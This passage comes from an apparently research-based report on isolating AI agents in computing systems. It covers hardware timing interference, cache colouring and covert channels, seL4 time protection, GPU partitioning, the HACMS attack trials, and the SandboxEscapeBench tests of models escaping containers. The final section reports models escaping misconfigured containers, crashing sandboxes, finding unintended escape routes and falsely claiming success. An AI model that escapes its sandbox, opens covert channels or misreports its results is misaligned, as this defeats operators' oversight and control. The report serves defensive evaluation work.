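The evidence for such estimates is often weaker than the word "certified" suggests. Engineers at Honeywell relied mainly on measurements, sometimes with an added margin, and used detailed path analysis and cycle counting in only a few critical places. A larger bound is also not always safer. Graydon and Bate describe two analysis tools, one of which gives a higher figure, but there is better evidence that the other works correctly. An engineer might reasonably trust the lower figure more, and they add that developers could then use it as both the low and the high bound. Burns and Davis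 agree that confidence may not always rise with the size of the bound, and say it would be hard to tell how much confidence a 10% increase would add.

The 14 ms estimate must also allow for delays from shared memory and caches, which an agent can cause even while it stays within its budget.

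## Hardware measurements: interference and timing leaks between isolated programs

Programs with separate memory and separate processor time still share the hardware between the processor and its memory. This sharing allows timing interference, in which one program delays another and may make it miss deadlines, and timing channels, which can leak secrets. A remedy for one problem may do little for the other.

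### How programs on separate cores delay each other

On a multicore processor, each core usually has small caches of its own and shares a larger one with the other cores. If an agent's program reads a large file on one core, the file's contents can push a control program's data out of the shared cache. The control program, running on another core, then has to fetch that data from main memory again, which takes longer. This delay occurs even though the agent's program has not read or changed anything that belongs to the control program.

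Memory requests that the caches cannot serve travel over an interconnect to a memory controller, which can handle only a limited number at once. If two cores send requests at the same time, one has to wait. Disk transfers by direct memory access (DMA) join the same queue, even while the agent that started them is idle.

Each of these delays is tiny, but a program may incur thousands of them in one run. The control task in the scheduling example had a bound of 14 ms and would have missed its deadline if it needed 17 ms. Suppose a program on a second core delays 30,000 of the task's memory accesses by 100 nanoseconds each (these numbers are also invented). That adds 3 ms, so the control task misses its deadline even though every program has stayed within its processor-time budget.

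### Measured slowdowns

*Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference in Single-GPU LLM Serving* (2026) tested a server running Mistral-7B, a small language model, on a graphics processor. The server's ordinary processor still had to prepare the model's work. When a program called stress-ng loaded that processor heavily, the model's output fell by 52%, and the average wait for the first piece of an answer rose from 1.0 to 2.9 seconds. The test then repeated this with several Linux settings that are meant to protect a program from its neighbours:

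| Protection | Loss of output under load | Increase in wait for first output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 183% |
| Ordinary priority setting | 52% | 171% |
| Control groups | 51% | 178% |
| Real-time priority | 22% | 191% |
| Placement by memory region | 46% | 105% |

Containers, which use control groups to limit processor time and memory, made almost no difference here. Real-time priority preserved much of the output but did not shorten the wait, and it reduced output by about 4% even when nothing else was running. The load competed for processor time as well as for caches and memory, so these figures do not show how much of the delay came from each.

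*Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) reports a narrower measurement of cache interference. On an Arm Cortex-A9 processor, a ray-tracing benchmark took turns on one core with a program that kept filling the caches. The benchmark ran about 6% faster when it had three quarters of the shared cache to itself than when it competed for all of it. On an Intel Core i7-4700, a lighting benchmark ran only 0.5% faster with the same change.

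Both tests report typical performance, but an engineer setting an execution-time bound needs the worst case. Khelassi (2026) argues in *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* that existing methods each examine only one aspect of interference and none covers the full interaction between software and hardware.

### Dividing caches, limiting bandwidth and leaving cores idle

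An operating system can divide a shared cache by choosing which memory each program gets. Any given page of memory can occupy only one part of the cache, and engineers call that part the page's colour. If the agent's pages and the controller's pages have different colours, neither program can push out the other's data. For a cache of size *S*, where each item has *w* possible places, and pages of size *P*, the number of colours is:

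*colours = S / (w · P)*

The Core i7-4700 has a 256 KB second-level cache with 8 possible places for each item. With 4 KB pages, this gives 8 colours, so the agent and the controller could have four each. The first-level data cache is 32 KB, also with 8 places per item, which gives only one colour, so colouring cannot divide it. This limit matters less for delay between cores because each core has its own first-level cache.

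Colouring usually slows programs only slightly. Ge and colleagues gave each benchmark half the cache, and most slowed by less than 1% on the Arm processor and less than 2% on the Intel one. The ray-tracing benchmark, which uses a lot of data, slowed by 6.5% when it ran alone in half the Arm processor's cache. Colouring also divides main memory, because a program can use only pages of its own colours. Sison notes in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* that the colours are all the same size and in fixed positions, so some memory tends to be wasted.

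Colouring does not reduce queues at the memory controller. Rapita Systems suggests addressing these by monitoring how much memory bandwidth each core uses while the system runs. An operator can then slow down a core that uses too much, but a fixed limit wastes bandwidth whenever the other cores don't need it. Some Intel processors have a built-in bandwidth limit, but it is only approximate.

The simplest remedy is to leave the other cores idle while the critical program runs. On a four-core chip, this leaves up to three quarters of the processing capacity unused. DMA transfers can still cause delays unless engineers also stop them.

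### What aviation guidance requires

Aviation authorities set out their expectations for multicore processors in CAST-32A, a 2016 position paper. EASA turned it into formal guidance in *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022), and the FAA followed with AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). The two guidance documents are substantially identical, according to Green Hills Software's *AC 20-193 Overview*. Manufacturers can propose another method, as they can under the guidance on integrated modular avionics.

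The guidance applies when at least two cores are active and any of the software, or the processor itself, needs Level A, B or C assurance. The manufacturer first documents the exact processor and its settings, including any energy-saving features that change a core's speed. It must then identify every interference channel and verify a remedy for each one that could affect the software. An interference channel is any property of the platform that could let one program interfere with another. Rapita Systems warns that some channels are undocumented, so engineers have to discover them. The manufacturer must also show that the programs' combined demands on memory and the interconnect stay within capacity in the worst case.

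If the manufacturer can show that the platform has robust partitioning, it may test each program and determine its worst-case execution time separately. Robust partitioning in time means that no partition exceeds its allocation of processor time, whether the other cores are all idle or all busy. Without robust partitioning, the manufacturer can test programs and determine their worst-case execution times separately only if it has protected them from interference. It has to test the rest on the real processor with all the software running. The FAA considers simulation less reliable because the mechanisms that cause interference are proprietary.

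Testing everything together would not work for an agent that writes new programs as it runs. The manufacturer would need to show that interference stays within a limit whatever program the agent runs, which is a much stronger claim than the measurements above can support.

For Level C software, the manufacturer can skip the interference analysis if the safety analysis does not call for robust partitioning, but it must then test all the software together. At Levels A and B, the manufacturer must also provide a way to detect and contain failures inside the processor. This may include an independent "safety net" outside the processor.

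The guidance does not cover two common features of servers. One is moving programs between cores while the system runs, which Linux does routinely. The other is simultaneous multithreading, where one core runs two or more programs at once. The FAA says that industry and the authorities do not yet know enough about multithreading to write guidance for it. A manufacturer can still propose either feature, but must show that the processor's behaviour remains predictable.

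### Timing channels and time protection

A program that finds its data missing from a cache can detect that something else has used the cache. By timing its own work repeatedly, it may learn which parts of the cache its neighbour uses and when. This is a side channel if the neighbour leaks the information by accident, and a covert channel if the neighbour deliberately varies its behaviour to send a message. A covert channel is usually faster, and it would be the main concern if an agent had access to secrets and could run code in another partition.

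Time protection, which Ge and colleagues built into a version of seL4, is meant to close the timing channels that the kernel's information-flow proof does not cover. The kernel colours the large caches, so that each partition uses a separate part of them. When it switches partitions, it clears everything the previous one left in the core, including the contents of the small caches and of the branch predictor, which stores patterns from a program's past branches to predict its next ones. Clearing takes longer if the previous partition changed a lot of data, and that delay could leak information, so the kernel always waits until a fixed time before starting the next partition.

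The kernel's own code also leaked information. When two partitions shared one kernel, a program in one could send about 395 bits a second to a program in the other by choosing which kernel services to use, even though the programs' own memory was coloured. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each partition its own copy of the kernel, with almost no shared data. They also kept each partition's device interrupts off during another's turn.

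To measure leakage, the researchers had one program send random symbols and calculated how much a second program could learn from each symbol on average. The table gives some of the results, in thousandths of a bit, for programs that take turns on one core.

| Hardware | Intel, unprotected | Intel, protected | Arm, unprotected | Arm, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 2,000 | 30.2 |
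| Address-translation cache | 2,300 | 16.8 | 600 | 1.9 |
| Branch history | 1,000 | 0.0 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 1,900 | 1.4 |

Random variation can make a closed channel appear to leak slightly. Of the protected figures in the table, only the 50.5 for Intel's second-level cache was too large to explain this way. Ge and colleagues attribute this leak mainly to the prefetcher, which loads data it expects a program to need. Turning the prefetcher off reduced the leak to 6.4. In a separate test across two cores, colouring stopped a spy program from following a decryption program's cache activity, which would have revealed the program's secret key.

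The protection added little overhead on the Intel processor. Switching partitions took about 30 microseconds, compared with 271 for clearing all the caches, and with turns of 10 ms the waiting time added about 0.7%. On the Arm processor, however, passing a message between programs became about 14% slower.

Some remaining problems were in the hardware. The Intel processor had no instruction to clear the prefetcher's memory or to clear only the first-level caches. The kernel had to fill those caches with its own data instead, and whether this removes everything depends on undocumented details of the chip. Time protection also does not cover the memory bus. Where covert channels matter, Ge and colleagues assume that only one partition runs at a time, though it may use several cores. When partitions run at the same time, time protection therefore does not guarantee that a control program will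 meet its deadlines.

### Later hardware and proofs

Researchers have since built the missing features into RISC-V processors, whose open design allows such changes. A new instruction, fence.t, clears everything on the core and then waits until a set time. On a simple core it added 0.4% to the chip's circuitry. *fence.t.s* (Wistoff, Heiser and Benini, 2024) adapted it to a faster core that runs instructions out of order, reducing performance by 1.0%. Sison describes a RISC-V platform that also has a last-level cache with partitions of adjustable size that the kernel can clear separately.

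*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) proved that a kernel prevents these leaks if it and the hardware meet certain conditions. The main obstacle was that nobody can predict the exact order in which a modern processor will access memory. The proof avoids this by using the set of all addresses the kernel might access while a partition runs. If that set stays inside the partition's share of the cache, the order does not matter.

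The work also exposed a mistake in the original design that the earlier measurements had not revealed. Ge and colleagues had loaded the kernel's few pieces of shared data into the cache at every switch, so that the cache would always be in the same state. Buckley and colleagues found that ordinary memory accesses cannot guarantee this unless the kernel's designers know the exact rule by which the cache discards data.

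No one has yet proved that seL4 itself meets the conditions. At a September conference, Sison (2026) reported in *Where are we with Time Protection* that the first approach would have broken at least 685 steps in seL4's existing proofs. The team has switched to a less disruptive method but has not finished the proof for the kernel's abstract specification. The proof for the C code depends on that proof. Liang's 2025 thesis demonstrated a method for the C code, but so far only on a small part of the kernel.

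Even the finished proof will initially cover only a single core and partitions that never communicate, so it would not apply to the agent that sends speed requests to a gateway. In that example, the gateway could read the agent's page but not write to it. Information could still leak back to the agent, because the gateway changes what is in the cache when it reads the page, and the agent could detect this. Sison describes a fix in which the system copies the data between two separate pages when it switches partitions, so that the agent and the gateway never share a page.

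### Shared graphics processors

Many AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and an AI-RAN server may use the same GPU to process radio signals. Nvidia offers several ways to share a GPU. Its Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets programs run at the same time, but they still share the caches and memory controls. Green Contexts reserve some of the GPU's computing units for each program but don't divide the memory. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the computing units, the second-level cache and the memory in hardware. According to *Flex-MIG* (2025), an Nvidia A100 can have up to seven such partitions.

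Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested how well each method prevents delay. They found the fastest rate at which an image-recognition model could run alone without any late answers, then ran a second copy beside it at increasing speeds. With MIG on an A100, a medium-sized model had almost no late answers. A larger model had some late answers when the second copy ran fast, so MIG reduced the interference but did not remove it.

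Partitioning also reduced capacity. One model's maximum rate fell from 95 images a second with the whole GPU to 76 in a MIG partition, although the two largest models lost no capacity.

Martín and colleagues also tested Jetson Orin boards, which are designed for robots and similar devices and don't support MIG. On the smaller board, Green Contexts failed to prevent delays, apparently because of limited electrical power. Two models together drew close to the board's 20-watt limit, and the GPU's clock dropped to about half speed. On a larger board with a 50-watt limit, isolation was nearly as good as with MIG. Even if a robot builder divided the computing units and memory perfectly, one program could still slow down another by using too much power.

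The aviation guidance would probably treat such a board as a shared processor. It exempts graphics processors that work under another core's control, but the exempt category excludes cores that share memory, as the Jetson's CPU and GPU do.

Two other studies concern slowdowns caused by interference. *Characterizing CUDA Locality Domains on Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimated that splitting a newer Nvidia GPU in half would make a task 1.43 times as fast if the halves did not interfere, but the measured speed-up was 1.02. The test imitated MIG without using it, so it does not show that MIG performs this badly, but it is a good reason to distrust estimates that assume no interference. *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025) points out that MIG partitions may still share the connection to the rest of the computer, and proposes moving a program away from a neighbour that uses this connection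 heavily.

*Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (2026) explains that a serious memory error in one program can also shut down every program sharing the GPU through MPS. The paper changes Nvidia's open-source driver to keep such errors from spreading.

Leakage results are less favourable to MIG. The survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) reports that MIG partitions share a cache for address translation, which two programs can use as a covert channel. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports more channels in Nvidia's GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU. The chip automatically moves frequently used data into the GPU's memory, and all MIG partitions share the counters and driver software that control this. Cooperating programs in separate partitions could exchange about 8,500 bits a second, enough to send a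 256-bit encryption key in about 0.03 seconds. A spy program could also identify which language model a neighbouring program was running with about 90% accuracy, and estimate the length of the text it processed to within about five tokens (short pieces of text) on average.

Each partition in that study belonged to a different container. Virtual machines may not prevent this kind of leak either. *NVBleed* (2025) measured leakage over the high-speed link between Nvidia GPUs. On Google's cloud, a program in one virtual machine could gather information about 3D rendering in another.

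Nvidia told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider their findings a security issue, because the leaked information is coarse and customers who don't trust each other do not share the link between GPUs. The researchers reply that their attack does not need that link. Nvidia's point about coarse information is reasonable for side channels, since the length of a prompt is much less sensitive than its contents, but it is weaker for covert channels, where the sender chooses what to reveal.

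## Field experience with partitioned and verified systems: attack trials, flaws and costs

Much of the public evidence on how verified separation kernels withstand attack comes from the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran it between 2012 and 2017. Several teams rebuilt vehicle software using formal methods, and a separate team of professional testers tried to break in.

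### The HACMS attack trials

The programme used two aircraft and two ground vehicles. The aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* lists the ground vehicles as a research robot and a heavy transport truck, but most published detail is about the aircraft.

Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, explain that the testers had all the documents and source code but at first could attack only remotely. They spent the first six weeks attacking the original vehicles and found serious flaws in every one. The quadcopter's radio link had no encryption, and the testers took control of the aircraft in flight. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, report that the testers compromised the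 Little Bird helicopter in less than an hour because of configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, they could then have crashed it or sent it anywhere they chose.

In the first phase, researchers rewrote much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language that rules out common memory errors. They proved that the aircraft would discard any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. The testers had another six weeks but failed to break in by radio.

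The second phase was closer to the situation of an AI agent. The researchers gave the quadcopter a second computer to match Little Bird's design. The flight computer kept the aircraft stable, while the mission computer communicated with the ground and ran seL4 with two partitions. One partition held the security-critical code, and the other held Linux and an unverified program that processed camera images. Boeing set up Little Bird in a similar way.

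This time the testers received administrator access to the Linux partition, so they could run any code there, much as a model can in Marchand and colleagues' container tests. After six weeks, they had not escaped from the partition or disrupted either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the partition while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera program, but everything the aircraft needed for flight kept working.

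In February 2017, Little Bird flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and an infected USB device attacked its mission computer. The camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

### What HACMS left unprotected

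In their final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, the testers recorded no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or isolation failures in the verified components. Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), the testing team's public account, says that the finished vehicles still had vulnerabilities. These lay outside what the proofs covered, so the two accounts do not conflict.

Some of these problems were in the specifications, and software that follows a flawed specification exactly can still be dangerous. The testers got an aircraft to leave the area that its software was supposed to keep it in. They also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Other weaknesses were in communications security, much of which DARPA had decided early on to leave out. Draper Laboratory also warns that people who are not experts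 in the verification tools may overestimate the guarantees the tools provide.

Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, even one that would destroy the aircraft, because they thought it wrong to limit a military operator in advance. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that the HACMS software is therefore vulnerable to any message that is correctly formed but harmful. The rebuilt aircraft would also carry out any command from an AI agent that had an authorised account.

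The trials are also weaker evidence for seL4's proofs than they may appear. The quadcopter's mission computer ran Linux in a virtual machine on a 32-bit Arm processor. For seL4 in that configuration, researchers had proved functional correctness but not integrity or confidentiality. Little Bird's mission computer originally had an x86 processor, for which seL4 still has no security proof. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial system without a proof. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because only the mission computer communicated with the outside world. The containment of the attacks is therefore evidence for the kernel's design and the arrangement of the components at least as much as for the proofs.

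Draper Laboratory's report only summarises the attacks and leaves the details to separate assessments, so readers cannot tell from it how thoroughly the testers examined each part. Six weeks of work by human experts is also a poor guide to what an automated attacker might find with much more time.

### Flaws in proved and unproved code

Other verified software has had flaws in similar places. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the instructions it produces match the original program. In 2011, John Regehr reported 325 bugs that a random testing tool had found in C compilers, including CompCert. Fisher and colleagues explain that CompCert's bugs were in an unverified first stage and in the proof's model of the hardware. CompCert's developers later fixed and verified the first stage. The proof did cover the middle stages, and in about six years of processor time the tool found none of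 the errors there that it had found in every other compiler.

The seL4 flaws that developers fixed in 2026 were also outside the proved code. A complete aircraft has many unproved parts in addition to the kernel's few.

Much of that list concerns configuration. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that a system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and that a mistake in setting them up could break the isolation. The researchers therefore generated the configuration automatically from a description of the components, along with a proof that it allows only the connections described. At the time, they had verified a model of the program that applies the configuration at start-up, but not the program's code. The tool that assembled each aircraft's complete software was mostly unverified.

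### INTEGRITY-178B and its withdrawn profile

INTEGRITY-178B, the commercial kernel from Green Hills Software, went through a formal government evaluation rather than an attack on a complete vehicle. In 2007, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published its requirements for this type of kernel in the Separation Kernel Protection Profile. A commercial laboratory examined INTEGRITY-178B against the profile and ran all of Green Hills's automated tests, which the company had designed to exercise every instruction and branch. An NSA team then tried to break in and concluded that the kernel could resist a highly capable attacker.

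*Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) is the official report from NIAP, the US scheme that oversees such evaluations. The report limits the result to one version of the kernel on one model of circuit card with one type of processor. It excludes device drivers that run with the kernel's privileges.

The evaluation also assumes that programs on the kernel can be trusted, given the data they can reach, not to exploit any remaining covert channels. That is reasonable for software from vetted suppliers, but not for an AI agent that may be following a stranger's instructions. The kernel can close most of these channels and slow down the rest, with some loss of performance. A customer who needed a specific limit on their speed would need further analysis, probably with help from Green Hills.

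Even the level of assurance is confusing. According to the 2008 report, the kernel satisfies "High Robustness" but does not technically meet any of the standard evaluation levels, which run from 1 to 7, because the profile had requirements of its own. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011), for a newer version on the same model of card, gives the level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness".

The NSA withdrew the Separation Kernel Protection Profile in 2011, citing the difficulty of keeping assurance up to date and problems of scale, cost and complexity on complicated commercial platforms. An online database of security certificates, sec-certs, records a 2009 update that covered a processor card for the F-35 fighter, but each new combination of kernel and hardware needed more evidence. The NSA still considered separation kernels a sound design choice, according to Aviation Today's *Relevance of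 Separation Kernel Protection Profile for Avionics Systems Debated* (2020). It had decided to stop certifying operating systems by themselves and to concentrate on evidence about the whole system in its operating environment.

Two competing suppliers disagree about how much the old certificate is still worth. Markus Jastroch of SYSGO, which sells the PikeOS kernel, told Aviation Today that to SYSGO's knowledge nobody had maintained such certificates since 2011, so any flaws discovered later remained in the certified products. Richard Jaenicke of Green Hills called this technically correct but irrelevant, saying that Green Hills gives customers newer code with equivalent evidence and that INTEGRITY-178 had no publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. That is a good record, but it would be more persuasive if we knew how many outsiders had looked for flaws. Jastroch's point is stronger for an operator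 who relies on the certificate alone, because the certificate covers neither newer hardware nor newer attacks.

### The dispute over the Boeing 787

In August 2019, Santamarta, of the security company IOActive, presented research on Boeing 787 software in *Arm IDA And Cross Check Reversing The 787 Core Network*. Santamarta had no aircraft to test. The software came from a public Boeing server, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Find Vulnerabilities in Boeing 787 Firmware* (2019).

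Schneier (2019), in *Software Vulnerabilities in the Boeing 787*, quotes Santamarta's main claim, that the crew information and maintenance system had many memory errors an attacker could use to gain a foothold in a restricted part of the aircraft's network. This system runs maintenance applications and pilots' electronic manuals. Santamarta also said that the aircraft's networks were not physically separate. If so, only software and network equipment would separate a compromised maintenance system from more critical systems.

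Boeing replied that the scenarios "cannot affect any critical or essential airplane system", according to ABC7 Chicago's *Boeing 787 jet entertainment system software vulnerable to hacking, engineer says* (2019). The company said that IOActive had examined one part of the network with "rudimentary tools", and that other defences would stop the attacks. Professional Security's *Boeing 787 leaked code exposes security flaw* reports that Boeing put a 787 into flight mode and had its own security engineers try to exploit the flaws. The FAA worked on the claims with Boeing and the Department of Homeland Security, and said it was "satisfied with the assessment of the issue".

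Santamarta found flaws in one system but did not demonstrate a path from there to the flight controls. According to WIRED's *A Boeing Code Leak Exposes Security Flaws Deep in a 787's Guts*, other specialists who reviewed the findings agreed that a full attack on the most sensitive systems was far from a material threat, but they found Boeing's lack of attention to security troubling. Boeing's test addressed the disputed question directly, but Boeing was testing its own product. Santamarta later wrote (Reversemode, 2022) that the original paper had acknowledged its limitations and asked for third-party verification. The FAA's endorsement carries weight, but it is not an independent attack trial like the one on Little Bird.

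### Running Linux on seL4

Most agents need ordinary tools such as Python and a command line, so an operator using seL4 would probably run the agent in a Linux virtual machine. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* gives a simplified account of how Boeing's engineers did something similar with Little Bird. They first moved all the mission computer's existing software into one virtual machine on seL4. This added no security, because the software was still all in the same partition.

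The engineers then split the software into two virtual machines, one for communicating with the ground and one for the camera, and moved their shared network connection into a separate component. Finally, they rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management functions to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine, where the testers later had administrator access.

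Each virtual machine needs a monitor to manage it, as in Firecracker. On seL4, the monitor is an ordinary program inside the partition. A flaw in the monitor can bring down that partition's Linux system, but the seL4 kernel still isolates the other partitions from it. In Firecracker, that isolation depends on the host's Linux kernel.

The virtual machine also adds unproved parts. If Linux controls a camera or network card directly, the device may use direct memory access (DMA), which falls outside seL4's proofs. Little Bird's network component was ordinary C code, and an attacker who took it over could alter or inject packets, though encryption would stop forged commands from reaching the flight computer. A compromised camera system could also send false data to the mission manager, which therefore had to check everything it received. An agent's gateway would also need to check everything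 it receives.

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that this method is less useful if the components or the connections between them change while the system is running, or if safety depends on many large trusted components. The method would suit an agent that needs only one Linux system and one gateway, but not one that keeps starting new services and connecting them to each other.

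### Labour and performance

Fisher and colleagues collected figures on what it took to verify several systems. Some of the original papers counted code and proof together.

| System | Size | Labour | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years | 227 processor cycles to send a message, compared with 206 for an unverified kernel |
| mCertiKOS | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year | Less than twice as slow on most benchmarks |
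| CompCert | 42,000 lines of code and proof | 3 person-years | Compiled programs run 7% to 12% slower than with ordinary GCC optimisation |
| FSCQ, a file system | 24,000 lines of code and proof | Less than 5 person-years | 80% of the speed of a simple unverified file system |

Designing and coding seL4 took two person-years, and the proof took eleven. The team spent another nine person-years improving its verification tools and methods. Fisher and colleagues suggest that verified code is usually slower because each shortcut for a common case needs its own proof, so researchers stop adding shortcuts once the code is fast enough.

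An operator who adopts seL4 unchanged does not have to repeat the proof. Most of the work is dividing up the existing software and rewriting its critical parts. Boeing's engineers converted Little Bird's mission software, originally 87,000 lines of C++, with some support from the researchers, which suggests that an ordinary engineering team could manage the work. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* concludes that building a system this way can cost less than traditional testing. That saving could appeal to an aircraft manufacturer, but it probably would not apply to a company that runs its agents in Docker and does not already pay for aircraft-style testing.

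During flight tests, Little Bird's safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled. This is encouraging for the control software, but it does not show how quickly programs run inside the Linux virtual machine. An agent that compiles code or processes large files could be slowed much more than a camera program.

Experts in formal methods are also scarce. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate of fewer than 5,000 worldwide, and note that more universities have since begun to teach the subject. DARPA reports that the HACMS tools are publicly available and have been passed to parts of the US government and industry. However, *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* notes that SMACCMPilot, the high-assurance autopilot from the quadcopter project, has not been widely adopted.

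### AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers verified isolation to ordinary cloud customers through its Nitro Isolation Engine. It announced the engine in December 2025 and made it generally available in June 2026 on virtual machines that use its Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) describes these virtual machines as the first in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation.

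AWS's Nitro Isolation Engine is a small program, written in Rust, that runs beneath AWS's existing hypervisor. It controls the hardware tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can use (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The larger hypervisor still creates, schedules and moves virtual machines (The Mainstream, *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*), but it has to go through the engine for anything that touches a customer's memory or processor registers. A bug in the larger hypervisor should therefore not be enough to expose one customer's data to another.

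AWS's researchers used Isabelle/HOL, as the seL4 researchers did. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026) report about 330,000 lines of models and proofs, up from 260,000 when AWS announced the engine. The proofs show that the verified operations follow their specification and that operations on one virtual machine leave another's private state unchanged. A further theorem, similar to noninterference, shows that this state stays hidden except for permitted disclosures.

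The proofs do not yet cover the whole engine. Becker and colleagues list the core operations for managing virtual machines as verified, but not yet the management of attached devices and virtual interrupts. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor", but only one component of that hypervisor is verified, and its proofs assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs.

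None of the properties AWS lists guarantees processor time, and the larger hypervisor still does the scheduling. The engine is therefore well suited to keeping customers' data apart, but its proofs do not show that a control program will meet its deadlines.

AWS markets Graviton5 for AI agents. Futurum Group's *AWS Graviton5 Reframes the CPU as Agentic AI Infrastructure* reports that Tacnode, whose platform supplies data to agents, has made Graviton5 the default processor for its AWS service. Supplying agents with data is much less risky than running code they write, so Tacnode's choice doesn't show how well the engine would contain a hostile agent. A customer who runs such an agent in its own virtual machine benefits from the verified boundary. But if the customer puts the agent in a container alongside other programs on the same virtual machine, the agent can escape the container and reach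 the other programs without crossing that boundary.

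## Controlled tests of AI agents in containers

Most of the public evidence on whether agents can break out of their sandboxes comes from tests in which researchers ask a model to try. The best documented is SandboxEscapeBench, created by the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and announced by AISI in March 2026. Other tests examine how often agents overstep their limits without being asked to.

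### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The benchmark has 18 tasks. Marchand and colleagues planted a weakness in each one, in one of three layers of software:

| Layer | Tasks | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration, which manages many containers at once | 4 | An account with too many permissions |
| Runtime, which sets up and starts each container | 8 | A container with access to the host's files or controls |
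| Host kernel | 6 | A known flaw in an old version of Linux |

Each container runs inside a virtual machine that serves as the host. The model succeeds only if it submits a secret string stored in a file on the virtual machine. A model that gets out of the container is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers can test escapes without risking their own computers.

The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and that its job is to get out, but it has to find the weakness itself. The prompt describes the work as helping an ethical security company and allows the model to do anything necessary. The model has no search tool. The researchers wrote a working solution for every task, so no failure is due to an impossible task.

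One expert rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two others independently gave similar ratings. Tasks rated 1 or 2 should take less than 30 minutes, and those rated 5 should take one to two hours.

The secret string is a useful safeguard because some models wrongly claim success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 87% of the failed runs the researchers examined.

### First results

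Each model had five runs at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per run. OpenAI's GPT-5 escaped in about 50% of its runs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in about 49%. Both escaped in 40% of runs at level 3, and neither solved any task at levels 4 and 5, so both must have escaped in nearly every run on the six easiest tasks. Those tasks involve a misconfigured container and no software bug.

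This is probably the most useful result for operators. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* warns that such mistakes are easy to make in developers' tools, improvised tests and fast-moving prototypes. Smaller models escaped much less often, with Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeding in 18% of runs and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16%.

Success rose by roughly the same amount each time the token budget doubled. Many runs cost about a dollar, so an attacker could afford a lot of attempts. Marchand and colleagues also tried telling the models what the weakness was. With a large budget, this roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5's.

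GPT-5.2 escaped in only 27% of runs, far fewer than its predecessor. Marchand and colleagues suggest that later training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Refusals may also have lowered its score, in which case the score understates its ability to escape. In 92% of its failed runs, GPT-5.2 stopped issuing commands before its budget ran out, which Opus 4.5 never did. About 46% of GPT-5.2's runs contained language that resembled a refusal.

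While the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four unintended ways out of the sandboxes. The researchers had missed these routes even though they meant each sandbox to have only one known weakness. They closed all four and checked the records of successful runs for others. A company that runs agents in Docker has probably checked its containers less carefully than the researchers checked their sandboxes.

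### Claude Mythos Preview and crashed sandboxes

Marchand and colleagues soon had to update the paper. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five runs. The token budget had risen from 2.5 million to 100 million per run, so the improvement was not due to the model alone.

The update compares Mythos Preview's 100% with 56% for Opus 4.5, although the original results give 49%. The 56% matches 10 tasks out of 18. It may be the share of tasks that Opus 4.5 solved at least once, which would make it the fairer comparison.

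Five runs at 18 tasks make 90 runs per model. Many of the failures in these longer runs involved a crash:

| Model | Failed runs | Failed runs in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 |

The models themselves caused the crashes while trying to escape, usually early in the run. Some crashes stopped only the container, while others, typically after an attack on the kernel, stopped the whole virtual machine.

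Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure to escape, because in practice it would attract attention and end the agent's access. That makes sense for a company protecting its data. But on a robot that runs an agent beside its motor control, a host crash would also stop the control program, so some of the benchmark's failed escapes would be serious accidents.

### What the benchmark leaves out

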